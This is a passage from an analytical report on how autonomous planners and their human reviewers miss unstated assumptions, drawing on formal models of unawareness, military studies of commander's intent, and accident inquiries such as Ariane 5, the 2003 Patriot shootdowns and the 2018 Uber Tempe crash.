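Let state 1 be the real situation. The agent is unaware of the event {2} in state 1 because picking out state 2 would split the group {2, 3, 4}. By the same test, it is unaware of {2} in states 3 and 4 but aware of it in state 2. In state 1, the agent considers state 2 possible, so it does not know that it is unaware of {2}, as KU introspection requires. All three axioms and necessitation hold in state 1. KU introspection fails in states 3 and 4, where the agent knows that it is unaware of {2}, but those states only describe what the agent in state 1 considers possible.

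Fritz and Lederman defend letting the axioms fail in some states, which readers may find odd, by pointing out that Dekel and colleagues also make an exception. The repair Dekel and colleagues suggest adds states in which a statement is neither true nor false, so ordinary logic fails there. Both sides keep their preferred rules in the real states and let some rules fail in the others. Fritz and Lederman keep the simpler mathematics, which seems a reasonable trade for anyone who wants to calculate with the model.

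They also separate three things that people mean by awareness:

- **Attending.** A Scotland Yard inspector knows perfectly well what it means for a dog to stay silent, but he does not think about it until Holmes mentions it.
- **Conceiving.** Somebody with no concept of a computer cannot wonder whether computers are getting cheaper.
- **Processing.** A person may understand every word of a very long logical formula and still be unable to work out whether it is true.

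Planning software fails to attend, roughly speaking, when it stores the date of a survey but never uses it in a plan. It fails to conceive when it has no variable for noise, and it fails to process when it has every variable it needs but runs out of time to calculate the answer. Language models often have the relevant concept but do not mention it, which is closer to a failure to attend.

Under the Plausibility axiom, an agent must be aware of anything it knows. Fritz and Lederman reject this axiom when awareness means attention, because a reader knew a moment ago that the universe contains more than four stars without thinking about it.

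They also found a new way for the standard model to collapse, even if the rules hold only in the real state. It uses two common assumptions: anyone aware of a combined statement is aware of its parts, and anyone aware of a statement's denial is aware of the statement. "It is raining" is logically equivalent to "it is raining, and there either is or is not a mast by the river". Standard models treat equivalent statements as one event, so if an agent is aware of the first statement, it is also aware of the longer one and therefore of its second part. That part is the denial of "there is a mast and there is no mast", so the agent is aware of this contradiction, and hence of the mast. By the same steps, it is aware of everything.

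Fritz and Lederman avoid the problem by rejecting the assumption about parts for attending and conceiving, though they accept that it may hold for processing. A person can conceive of the contradiction "there is a sheep and there is no sheep" without any concept of a black hole, even though these models treat it as the same event as "there is a black hole and there is no black hole". Their defence works if equivalent statements count as the same event, as economists usually assume. That is less natural for software, which stores variables and sentences. A planner with a field for rain does not thereby have one for masts, even though some statements about rain are logically equivalent to statements about masts.

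### Models with more than one state space

Most researchers responded to the theorem by building richer models. Dekel and colleagues had already identified the likely source of the problem. A standard model uses the same states to describe the world as an outside analyst sees it and as the agent sees it. But if the agent is unaware of something, its own descriptions should leave it out.

Schipper, who helped develop one of the main alternatives, explains it with the sale of a firm worth $100 a share. The owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would take $20 off each share, and the buyer is aware of a possible innovation that would add $20. The owner knows the buyer hasn't thought of the lawsuit, and the buyer knows the owner hasn't thought of the innovation. Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Schipper represent this with four state spaces. The largest describes both the lawsuit and the innovation,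 two smaller ones describe one each, and the smallest describes neither. The owner's beliefs belong to the space that describes only the lawsuit, where the owner considers both "lawsuit" and "no lawsuit" possible but no state describes an innovation.

In the same scheme, the bridge planner's own space describes only wind and radio links. A larger space also describes noise and whether the camp is awake, and leaving those details out turns each of its states into a state in the planner's space. "Strong wind, working radio, camp awake" and "strong wind, working radio, camp asleep" both become "strong wind, working radio". The model can therefore represent, without contradiction, what the planner is unaware of.

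However, the planner cannot write down the larger space, so someone else has to. The same limit applies to the earliest formal model, which Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern published in 1988. It lists the statements each agent is aware of in each state. Schipper objects that such a model suits an outside observer better than the agent it describes, because a buyer who saw the whole model would learn about the lawsuit from it. Likewise, a preview that showed the planner's position in the larger space would have to mention noise, which would give the operator the missing warning.

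### Knowing that something is missing

Under KU introspection, an agent cannot know that it is unaware of a particular event, but it can know that it is unaware of something, which Dekel and colleagues call quite plausible. Fritz and Lederman's four-state model contains such an agent. In each state, the agent is unaware of at least one event, so in state 1 it knows that it is unaware of something. But there is no single event that it is unaware of in all four states, so it cannot say which event it is unaware of. For example, it is aware of {2} in state 2, and every other candidate fails in a similar way.

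Real agents may be less sure of themselves than that. Schipper reports that a 2009 model by Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo allowed an agent to know that it was unaware of something. The model could not represent an agent that wonders whether it has thought of everything, but a revised version in 2013 could. The logician Walker reached a similar result more simply by adding the statement "this agent is aware of everything" to the language, so that an agent can be unsure whether it is true. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø developed a theory of choice in which a person gives some probability to discovering a consequence they cannot yet imagine.

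*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) works out whether such knowledge would help a planner find the gap in a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard way to model a series of decisions. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The paper adds actions that the decision maker is unaware of, and a special action, "explore", that may reveal one of them. If j actions remain to be found, D(j, t) is the probability that the t-th attempt to explore succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed.

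How D changes with t depends on the search. Someone feeling for the power button on a new phone has a better chance with each attempt, because less of the surface is left to check. Someone looking for a mathematical proof may grow less hopeful with each failure, because there may be no proof. If someone tries possibilities at random, the chance stays the same.

In one of their examples, the decision maker knows almost everything. There is one state and there are two actions, of which it already has one. It knows that the other action exists and exactly how large a reward it brings. The chance of finding it is 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second and 1/16 on the third, or 1/(t + 1)² in general. The chance that it is still missing after t attempts is

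(3/4) × (8/9) × … × (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1))

The chance that the decision maker has still not found the missing thing is 75% after one attempt, 55% after nine and 50.5% after 99. This chance never falls to 50%, so after any number of attempts the decision maker will more likely than not still be searching, even though it knows that one thing is missing and what that thing is worth.

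Whether a system can learn to act almost as well as possible depends on the sum of its chances of discovering a missing action over an endless series of attempts. If the sum is finite, and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no method can guarantee near-optimal results. If the sum is infinite, an algorithm by Halpern and colleagues eventually achieves them, although it may take exponentially long. For example, a constant 5% chance per attempt finds a missing action within 99 attempts about 99.4% of the time. Halpern and colleagues expect conditions this favourable when a computer learns to fly a helicopter, because engineers can divide the possible control movements into a finite set and try them at random.

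The bridge planner's problem is harder than the helicopter's. Halpern and colleagues concentrate on missing actions because they consider missing states a lesser problem. Their reason is that a decision maker discovers a new state by arriving in it. That is acceptable in a video game or a simulator, but here the new state is a camp full of frightened people. Halpern's method also needs the function D as an input. An engineer can estimate D for a finite set of control movements, but has little basis for estimating it for everything a planner might have left out.

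### What a planner could still print

One of the theorem's premises, KU introspection, rules out an agent naming a specific gap in its awareness. The argument for this premise is that an agent can't know it is unaware of E without having E in mind. Fritz and Lederman's reply keeps the premise for real situations. They showed that ordinary models allow more unawareness than Dekel and colleagues thought, but the agent in their four-state model still cannot name what it is unaware of.

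A planner could still display "aircraft noise: not modelled" if an engineer had typed that into a file, and this is compatible with the axioms. Dekel and colleagues distinguish a doctor who did not foresee a disease like AIDS decades before it appeared from one who has heard the name but can't explain it. Only the first is unaware in their sense. The planner is like the second doctor because it has a label for noise but no way to reason about it. Such a label can be very useful to an operator, but an engineer has to think of noise before the planner can display it.

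A planner can also warn in general terms that its model may be incomplete, and the models of Halpern, Rêgo and others show how to express this without contradiction. To be more informative than McCarthy's conjecture, the warning would have to be stronger on some missions than on others. It would therefore have to depend on something the software can measure, such as how far a mission's conditions differ from those in which engineers tested the software.

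Someone else can still find the gap under this theory. In Schipper's example, the owner knows that the buyer has not thought of the lawsuit. In the same way, a commander can know that the planner has no concept of noise, and an engineer who hears about it can add the variable. This works only if the other person does not share the gap. The three axioms apply to people as well as machines. Dekel and colleagues had in mind people like the man with the driveway, but the axioms also cover an operator who has never wondered how valley walls affect the sound of an engine.

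## Do human subordinates have the same blind spots?

Like an autonomous system, an army captain cannot list valley walls as an assumption if he has never thought about them. Armies still send captains out after checking their plans in a backbrief, even though those plans contain many unstated assumptions. This practice gives only limited support for trusting a machine's plan preview about as much as a captain's backbrief, because backbriefs between people work less well than that argument requires, and a captain's unstated knowledge can still affect what he does.

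### Thirty-two surprises

Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, tested whether subordinate commanders would do what their superiors wanted when events departed from the plan. Four active-duty U.S. Army battalions took part, each with its commander and four of his company commanders. The simulation ran as follows:

1. Each battalion commander and his staff received an order from brigade, the next level up. They wrote their own order from it, including a statement of intent.
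2. The company commanders wrote their orders in turn and briefed them back to the battalion commander.
3. An investigator read the orders and invented two surprises for each battalion. In one, something blocked the unit's assigned mission, although the battalion commander's larger aim was still achievable. In the other, the unit did unexpectedly well and had to decide what to do next.
4. The battalion commander explained how he expected his company commanders to respond.
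5. Each company commander thought aloud on video about what he would do.
6. The battalion commander watched the videos and judged whether each response matched his intent.

Sixteen company commanders each faced two surprises, for a total of 32 episodes. The battalion commanders judged that the response matched what they wanted in 17 of them, or 53%. Shattuck and Woods considered that count too generous. In three of the 17, the company commander had chosen to stay where he was because he misread the information, and this happened to be what his superior wanted. In three more, the decision differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because his subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Without those six, the responses matched in 11 episodes, or 34%.

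The lower figure is strict because Shattuck and Woods removed undeserved matches but do not report a similar search among the 15 mismatches, where a company commander may have served the intent well in a way his superior had not considered. With only 32 episodes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%, and the uncertainty is greater still because the episodes came from just four battalions. The surprises were also designed to go beyond the written plan, so the figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary orders fail. Because every company commander gave a backbrief, the study cannot show how much the backbriefs helped. It does show that a subordinate can brief his plan to his superior and still misjudge what the superior would want once the plan stops working.

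The company commanders who matched the intent began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the intent statement and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units. Most of those who failed did not mention the intent. One misjudged times and distances and ordered a response that his unit could not have completed in time. A few waited for more information before acting. Some kept to their assigned mission even after a major event nearby had endangered the battalion's larger aim.

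Shattuck and Woods also criticized the intent statements. Army commanders learned to include a purpose, a method and an end state, and the method was often so specific that it amounted to a fixed route through the battle, which is little help once something unexpected blocks it. In the bridge example, "stay outside this line" is that kind of instruction. "Do not disturb the people in the camp" describes a result, which a subordinate can still aim for after families have put up tents beyond the line.

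### What people leave unsaid

A commander who orders a pilot to watch a bridge expects the pilot to know, without being told, that people asleep nearby can hear engines. He also expects the pilot to know that he expects this. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) calls such mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions *common ground*. People can leave most things unsaid because each expects the other to fill in the gaps the same way.

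Clark and Brennan call the work of adding to common ground *grounding*. Two people in a conversation keep doing this work until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes. This may help explain the results from the battalions. An ordinary backbrief can stop once the subordinate understands the order well enough to carry out the plan, which takes less understanding than acting as the superior would when the plan fails.

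How much a reply shows about what the listener understood depends on its form. A caller who repeats a telephone number shows that he heard it. In the calls to British directory enquiries that Clark and Brennan cite, customers repeated the number more than 70% of the time. People often reply in different words to check which person or object somebody means. In one recorded conversation, a speaker mentions a "young gentleman" from the park, and the listener asks whether he means Joe Wright. The speaker had not said the name, so the listener must have supplied it from his own knowledge. A reply can also expose a mistake by accident. In a Marx Brothers joke, Groucho tells Chico that he wants him to meet Mr Jones, and Chico agrees and asks where, having mistaken an introduction for a request to meet Mr Jones somewhere.

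The preview's "Bridge under observation until 0600" is close to a repeated telephone number, because it shows only that the software received the order.

The medium also changes how much effort a check takes, and Clark and Brennan predict that people will choose whichever methods take the least joint effort. Face to face, a listener can look puzzled, interrupt or point at the map. A letter can be reread, but each question about it takes time. A plan preview is more like a letter, because the operator can study it closely but can ask what a term means only if somebody, or some part of the software, can answer.

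Human teams also expect their members to repair misunderstandings. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* describes a "Basic Compact", an often tacit agreement that everyone shares responsibility for establishing common ground and repairing it when necessary. A pilot who noticed tents outside the camp boundary would normally report them, even if nobody had ordered him to look for them. In *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming*, Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik (2022) analyse the components of common ground as a step towards software agents that can do part of this work.

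### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Some of what a pilot brings to a mission would not come out in a backbrief, however long it lasted. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, observes that people know things they cannot tell. A cyclist keeps his balance without being able to explain how, and may even be completely wrong about how he does it. Polanyi argues that this happens because people attend to a whole, such as a face or a bicycle ride, while relying on details they are not attending to.

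Some of those details can be recovered. Motion studies, for example, identify muscle movements that a skilled person makes but cannot describe. Polanyi thought such analysis was always incomplete. He mentions that the British police had witnesses choose from a file of 550 facial features to construct a likeness, but the picture served only as one clue among others. He also argued that a teacher cannot put all of a skill into instructions, and that pupils have to discover the rest themselves. Commander's intent leaves a similar gap for subordinates to fill.

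A captain asked to list everything his plan assumes would therefore produce an incomplete list, and some of his explanations might be wrong. In this respect he is not much better off than the planner. But his unstated knowledge can still affect his decisions. A pilot who never mentions that sound carries at night may still choose a more distant orbit on seeing a sleeping camp. The bridge planner has no knowledge of noise, so noise cannot affect its choice of route.

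The philosopher John Searle argued that a sentence has a definite meaning only against what he called the *Background*, a set of abilities and habits that are not themselves statements. "Cut the grass" and "cut the cake" contain the same verb, but readers know that each calls for a different kind of cutting. Somebody could write a rule that spells out the difference, but readers would need their own Background to apply it. Likewise, a commander could write a longer order and still depend on the reader to take it in the ordinary way.

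### Literal-minded machines

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1950 about machines that have no such reader. David Woods, who co-wrote the battalion study, took up the warning in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (2002) and called it "Norbert's Contrast". The contrast is that artificial agents are literal-minded and disconnected from the world, while people are sensitive to context and have a stake in what happens. Woods and the psychologist Erik Hollnagel returned to it in a 2006 book.

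Woods uses "literal-minded" to describe a system that cannot tell whether the world in its model is the world it is actually in. Such a system can do the right thing for its model and cause harm because the real world is different (Woods, 2025, *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, seminar slides). The bridge planner does this when it picks a good route around the camp as it was last month. A pilot on the same route might see the new tents, and he would have reasons to care about them that are not in the order, such as sympathy for the families or fear of being blamed.

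Shattuck and Woods cite a field study in which technicians made up for this kind of gap in an expert system, a program that guides a user through a problem with rules taken from specialists. In 78% of cases, the correct path to a solution departed from the predetermined procedure, and the technicians had to supply knowledge that the program lacked. The study is good evidence that people can go beyond a machine's instructions when they need to, but it does not show how often they do so wrongly. Studies of nuclear power plants found that some operators followed rules after circumstances had changed, while others departed from them without knowing enough to do so successfully.

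Woods presents the contrast as a tendency generalised from observational research, not as a measured difference. He argues that people and computers start from opposite points and fall back to them unless somebody outside keeps working to prevent it. Engineers can thus make a machine less literal, but he expects this to take continuing effort.

### Where the contrast weakens

The company commanders who would not leave their assigned mission were being literal-minded too. They had the information that should have changed their minds but did not use it.

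People may also share less than they think. The officers in the battalion study belonged to one army and had learned one doctrine, so they should have had much in common. They had worked for their battalion commander for anywhere from a week to 21 months, but those who had served longer did not seem to match his intent more often. Some superiors and subordinates disagreed about the meaning of doctrinal terms, which is an ontology mismatch between two people. Officers from different services or countries, or a soldier and a civilian engineer, would probably have even less in common. If two people fill a gap differently and each assumes the other filled it the same way, neither has a reason to mention it.

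The contrast with humans is weaker for newer AI systems. Language models have absorbed from human writing much of the ordinary knowledge that older planners lacked, including that aircraft are loud and that people sleep at night. Such a model might raise the noise problem without being asked, though how reliably models do this needs to be tested. In his 2025 slides, Woods still applies Wiener's warning to AI agents, arguing that more capable agents will receive more authority and do more damage when they go wrong. That is a reason for caution, but it does not show that language models follow instructions as literally as route planners do.

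His description of machines as disconnected from the world is more accurate. A model may have learned that camps grow, but it cannot detect that this camp has grown until somebody gives it a newer picture. What it has learned can also fail to reach the aircraft if it passes the mission to a conventional planner that accepts only coordinates and times.

A sensible remark from a model is also weaker evidence about the rest of its knowledge than the same remark from a pilot. A pilot who mentions engine noise has probably flown at night, so a commander can infer much else that the pilot would know from that experience. A language model may have learned the same fact from text, without the experience that would make those inferences safe.

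### What a backbrief tests

In a backbrief, the commander hears a plan that a subordinate made from his own knowledge of how such missions go, so what the plan leaves out can be revealing. If a captain posts nobody to watch the riverbank under the bridge, the commander may wonder why, since an experienced soldier would normally think of it, and the captain can explain. The autonomous planner also leaves the riverbank unwatched, but it would do so on every mission because its definition of observation covers only the bridge deck.

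A restatement is useful only if a misunderstanding would have changed it. The planner's "observation" would have been the same either way, and so would a captain's restatement if he only repeated the commander's own phrases.

Shattuck and Woods suggest a more demanding check, in which the commander asks how the subordinate would apply the intent in hypothetical situations. For example, the commander might ask what the captain would do if families had put up tents beyond the line. If the captain would keep to the old line instead of moving the aircraft further out, the commander learns before take-off that the captain has misunderstood the purpose of the restriction.

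The same question reveals much less about the planner. If an operator enters a larger boundary, the routes will move, but only because the planner avoids whatever area it has on record. A captain who answered the question might also mention the noise without being asked.

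## Which accidents came from an assumption that nobody was shown?

The bridge mission is invented, so nobody can check whether its hidden assumptions would have mattered. In real accidents, investigators work back from the wreckage to the condition that failed. Official reports cover three such accidents well: a rocket in 1996, an air defence battery in 2003 and a self-driving test car in 2018. The official findings on a fourth case, a strike on a school in 2026, are still unpublished. The same questions apply to each case: what people or software assumed; whether the assumption was in code, data, a requirement or a procedure; who knew about it; and whether a plan preview would have revealed it. The official reports describe no plan preview in the first three cases, so answers to the last question are judgements about a display that did not exist.

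### Ariane 5, 1996

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket flew normally for about half a minute, then swerved, broke up and exploded. The independent inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the fault to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. The system's software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

1. Before launch, one function in that software works out the directions of gravity and north. Its calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still.
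2. On Ariane 4, the function kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. This let the launch team restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds, without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. Ariane 5 did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share software.
3. The function calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it into a 16-bit number, which cannot exceed 32,767.
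4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. The value passed the limit, the conversion failed, and the unit shut down, as its specification required.
5. The back-up unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier.
6. The main computer read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data. It swung the nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not happened.

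Engineers had considered this limit years before. They found seven variables whose conversion could cause such an error, but they also wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%, so they protected only four. They left three unprotected, including the horizontal one, because they believed each was either physically limited or had a large safety margin. Partners at several contractual levels agreed. On Ariane 4 the horizontal value never came near the limit during those 40 seconds.

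The assumption, which a few engineers had stated, became an implicit default when the software moved to a new rocket. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no direct justification for the assumption in the source code, and concluded that the volume of documentation had obscured it from outside reviewers, though not deliberately. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so the unit's specification contained neither the limit nor the flight path that would exceed it.

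The shutdown rested on a second assumption, that faults would be random hardware failures. The Ariane programme designed its error handling for these, because if one unit breaks by chance, its twin probably still works. But a design error is in both units, so both can fail the same way. The Board traced this assumption to a view that software is correct until shown to be at fault, and recommended treating software as faulty until shown to be correct.

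A preview of the planned trajectory would not have revealed the fault, because there was nothing wrong with the trajectory. The project ran something close to a preview, a large number of simulated flights. These used much of the real equipment, but in 1992 the project had decided to replace both inertial units with software models, partly because it considered the units already qualified. The simulations therefore did not show the failure. The Board found that including the real units could have exposed the fault. A written declaration of the unit's limits would also have exposed it, because anyone could then have compared those limits with the trajectory.

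### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar marked the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, heading straight for them. They queried it through the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which prompts a friendly aircraft to reply automatically, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

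The software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its airfield met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. In this ontology mismatch, the crew took the symbol to mean a missile, but the software applied it to anything that flew like one of many missiles and sent no IFF reply.

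Treating a missing IFF reply as a sign of an enemy also resembles the closed-world assumption. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado did not reply because its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit might not have displayed. The battery could send the encrypted query, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although loading them would have helped only if the Tornado could still answer in that mode.

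Knowledge of these weaknesses was scattered. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that the encrypted IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Board's members were puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The Tornado's crew had procedures for flying without IFF but did not know that theirs had failed. The people who wrote the return routes had not accounted for the Patriot batteries' positions. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider air picture. According to the Board, people tend to assume air defence systems routinely share such data, which was far from true.

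The operating procedures also assumed a different kind of war. Patriot ran largely automatically, and its crews had learned to trust the software, which would make sense under heavy missile attack. In the 30 days of the campaign, batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software wrongly marked one friendly sortie in 4,000 as a missile, it would produce about ten false alarms, and more than half of the marked targets would be friendly. In an attack by 900 missiles, ten false alarms would be about 1% of the marked targets. At that error rate, a crew should trust the same missile symbol much less in this campaign than in a heavy attack.

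Patriot missiles also shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system classified the plane as a ballistic missile. According to a press article in the AI Incident Database, US Central Command's published summary does not explain how the operators mistook the plane for a faster missile.

The radar symbol was the nearest thing to a preview that the Tornado's attackers had, and it showed a conclusion without the criteria behind it. A better screen could have added that the battery had no unencrypted codes loaded. It could also have shown the criteria, but someone would first have had to suspect that they were too broad, and a crew with one minute would have had little time to read them. No screen at the battery could have revealed the fault in the Tornado, because the battery received no reply from the aircraft.

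### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber had converted for automated driving struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. A human operator sat behind the wheel. The main account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

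The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software failed to predict her path correctly. It predicted where an object would go by classifying it and assigning it a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would continue along the lane. An object classed as "other" got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. A pedestrian got a goal only if there was a crosswalk nearby. Without one, the software could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed, but only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one. Each time it changed her class, it also discarded the record of where she had been.

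The second-by-second data, which also appear in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, show the result:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
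| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than the design permitted. The software then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres. By then, the permitted braking still could not prevent the crash, so the software planned only a gradual slowdown and sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

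Uber's design relied on the human operator to act in an emergency. The operator spent about five of the last six seconds before the crash looking down towards where she had put her phone, and the NTSB named her distraction by the phone as the probable cause. The assumption that an operator would keep watching was in Uber's written procedures, where anyone could question it, and Uber could have checked it with the camera it had pointed at the operator. The NTSB listed Uber's weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

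The company also knew that people cross away from crosswalks. Its test operators told investigators that they occasionally met such pedestrians, and its training prepared operators for them. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. But crossing away from a crosswalk was not a goal that the software could assign. Similarly, the commander at the bridge knows about engine noise, but the planner has no information about it.

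A preview of the route before departure would have looked fine, since the car was on a mapped road, in dry weather and within its speed limit. It could also have included the rule that pedestrians away from a crosswalk have no goal, because that rule was part of the design. An operator who had just been taught about jaywalkers might well have objected. During the drive, the operator's tablet showed the route and the car's movement. A screen with predicted paths would have shown a bicycle moving along the next lane while a woman was walking across it, but an operator who was looking up could have seen her sooner through the windscreen.

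It is unclear how much the missing goal mattered by itself. Uber later replayed the crash data through newer software, which recognised the woman as a pedestrian and began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. But besides allowing for jaywalkers, that version kept an object's history when its class changed, no longer delayed braking, and included other improvements. Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have been enough without any of these changes. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, it avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber had switched it off during automated driving, partly because Uber's radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other.

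### The Minab school strike, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. Newsweek's "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (November 2026) reports that the strike killed about 120 children. News organisations, including 95.5 WSB in "A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago" (2026), attribute the strike to a US missile.

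The Pentagon's report on the strike was still unpublished on 26 November, according to Newsweek. The investigation began in March, and investigators interviewed service members who took part in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Reuters, 2026). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, said that the report had been nearly finished for months and that the Pentagon would withhold it until after the elections of 3 November at the earliest.

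Accounts of the cause therefore rest on what officials have told journalists. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) cites officials involved in the internal investigation, but Press TV is an Iranian state outlet, and Iran was the country attacked.

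The software's role in this strike is disputed. US forces used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault ("Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery", Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had in this strike ("Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...", The Next Web, June 2026).

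If an old record marked the school as a military target, the error would resemble the out-of-date camp boundary in the bridge example. But the reports of ignored warnings suggest a different failure, in which someone put the assumption into words by warning that the intelligence was old, and the people who received the warning did not act on it. A better list of assumptions would not have helped them much. Both accounts could be true of different people at different stages. To settle this, the findings would have to include how old the target record was, who could see its age, who received which warning, and what the software contributed. Nothing published so far establishes that anyone approved the strike from a plan preview.

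### The limits of accident evidence

Only the Ariane 5 inquiry could show beyond reasonable doubt how a false assumption led to the loss. The investigators recovered both inertial units, read the details of the failure from the units' memory, and reproduced the chain of events on the ground using the actual flight trajectory. The Defense Science Board wrote that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the Patriot incidents, and its full report is classified.

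Tacit assumptions are only one of several explanations for these accidents. The British inquiry named eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, from crew training to airspace planning, and the minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". Official findings would also support treating the Tornado as a case about training and Tempe as a case about distracted operators.

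Hindsight also makes a false assumption look more obvious than it was. The unprotected conversion on Ariane 5 was one of thousands of potential problems that reviewers had to deal with before the explosion, and the Inquiry Board acknowledged that such design errors are not easy to detect. Broad missile criteria would have looked prudent if Iraq had fired an unfamiliar missile. The objection about hindsight has less force where people had evidence at the time. Uber taught its operators about jaywalkers before the crash, and exercises had exposed the weak IFF system before the war.

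The largest gap is that nobody counts the tacit assumptions that do no harm. The reports give some idea of how often a few known assumptions, or groups of them, were harmless. Ariane 4 flew with the same unprotected conversion and never had this failure. Uber's cars completed tens of thousands of runs along the Tempe route, although the software probably changed over that time. Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft in a war in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. But the reports don't show how many other assumptions the same systems contained, so the accidents can't be used to calculate the rate at which tacit assumptions cause harm.

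The closest thing to such a count comes from the Ariane 5 inertial unit, where engineers had left three variables unprotected. One of them led to the loss of the rocket, and the Board attributed no failure to the other two.

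## Do people reviewing a plan notice what it leaves out?

Reviewers often miss what a plan leaves out, even when the missing fact is elsewhere on the same screen. An operator reading a plan preview has to spot gaps much as a commander does in a backbrief. Many psychology experiments have tested whether agent transparency helps, and they show that it usually helps people accept good plans. The evidence that it helps them reject bad ones is weaker, and nearly all of it comes from tests in which the reviewer could see or had been told what the machine got wrong. Older research on diagrams of why a car won't start resembles the bridge mission more closely.

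### How experimenters make the machine wrong

The IMPACT experiments, which tested interfaces for one operator supervising many vehicles, included deliberate mistakes to test whether people would catch them. In each of eight missions, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second as an alternative. The recommendation was right in five missions and wrong in the other three because of intelligence or a commander's instruction that the participants had been given. Participants could find the mistake by remembering that message and comparing it with the plan.

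Researchers report a *hit rate*, the share of right recommendations that people accept, and a *correct rejection rate*, the share of wrong ones that they refuse. Both are necessary because a person who accepts everything has a perfect hit rate but catches no mistakes. In a 2016 IMPACT experiment by Mercado and colleagues, both rates rose as the display added the agent's reasons and predictions to its recommendation. A later IMPACT experiment with 53 participants also found that fuller displays improved people's decisions.

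These results support transparency, because the better display helped busy participants use what they had been told. Other researchers have had less success with similar tasks. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, more transparency made people worse at telling right advice from wrong, and they rejected wrong advice less often.

### The symbol that isn't there

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes an experiment with something very like a gap in a plan preview. Each of 131 students completed 200 missions, choosing one of two uncrewed vehicles each time. A program called the Recommender advised them and was right 75% of the time. Half the missions had a sparse display, and the other half had a fuller one that showed the Recommender's calculation. On the fuller display, a factor that the Recommender had overlooked looked like this:

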